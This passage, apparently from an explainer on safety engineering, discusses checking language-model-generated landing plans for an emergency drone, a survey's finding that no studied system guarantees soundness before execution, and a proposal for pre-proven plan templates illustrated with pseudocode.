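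How much this matters depends on when the translation happens. Engineers can translate lasting safety rules before the drone enters service, and reviewers can then spend weeks looking for missing brackets. An instruction that arrives during an emergency gets no such review. It therefore seems sensible to settle the safety rules in advance and let the language model translate only the goal. A mistranslated goal may then send the drone to the wrong landing site, but the check would still keep it away from the motorway.

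### Does anything guarantee a new plan before it runs?

Dantas and colleagues conclude that none of the 38 studies they examined gives soundness guarantees before execution for plans that an agent assembles dynamically. A sound check never approves a plan that breaks the rule being checked.

Some of the systems in this section seem to be exceptions if the claim is taken literally. SafeInferCom's validator and GARV both examine a complete new plan before anything moves, and are sound relative to their models if the software is correct. SafeGate's plan check has the same aim. None of these systems is among the 38 studies.

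But the survey is mainly about agents that choose one action, observe the result and then choose the next. Such agents have no complete plan to check in advance, and none of these four systems gives them one. The conclusion holds for these agents, but it doesn't extend to systems that commit to a whole plan before acting. The drone should be one of those systems. It can have its full landing plan checked before it leaves the chimney, and if the yard turns out to be occupied, it can make another plan and have that checked too.

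The survey is also incomplete. A single reviewer selected the 38 studies, and when three of the survey's authors later repeated the search, they agreed on 11 relevant studies it had missed, ten of which had been available at the time.

### Plan templates with a proof

For plans assembled while a system is running, Dantas and colleagues propose *verified plan templates*. Engineers prove in advance that a plan with blanks is safe for every permitted way of filling them. During operation, a program checks only that the new plan fits the template. Dantas and colleagues compare this to generic code in programming, where a compiler checks a general procedure once and each use relies on that check.

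A template for the drone could look like this, with the energy in watt-hours:

```
land_at(site, heading):
    requires  site is on the surveyed list
              heading is an approved approach to site
              charge >= flight_energy(site, heading) + 4 + 5
    steps     fly_to(site, heading)
              confirm_clear(site)
              descend(site)
              stop_motors
```

The 4 covers the descent, and the 5 is the reserve that ruled out the quarry. Engineers would prove once that, if `flight_energy` is accurate, any landing that meets the three requirements keeps its reserve and ends at a surveyed site. The on-board check then consists of a few comparisons, which a small computer can finish in well under a millisecond.

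Autoland already works much like this, with a fixed sequence and blanks for the runway and the route. A language model could fill in the blanks from information that nobody had put into a standard form. It could turn the gatekeeper's radio message into `land_at(football_pitch, north)`, if the pitch is on the surveyed list. The template limits the harm from a misinterpreted message, because the drone might fly to a different surveyed site but would still have enough charge to land there.

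It also keeps the drone from using a safe place that isn't on the list, even if the language model finds one. Engineers could add more templates, but a plan that chains several together also needs proof that each one ends in a state from which the next can safely start. Dantas and colleagues list this proof as an open problem when an agent assembles the chain during operation.

The proposal to use templates is a direction for research and comes without a working system, so nobody knows how many real emergencies a small set of templates would cover. Engineers could get a first estimate by reviewing reports of past drone failures and counting the failures in which a template would have led to a safe landing.
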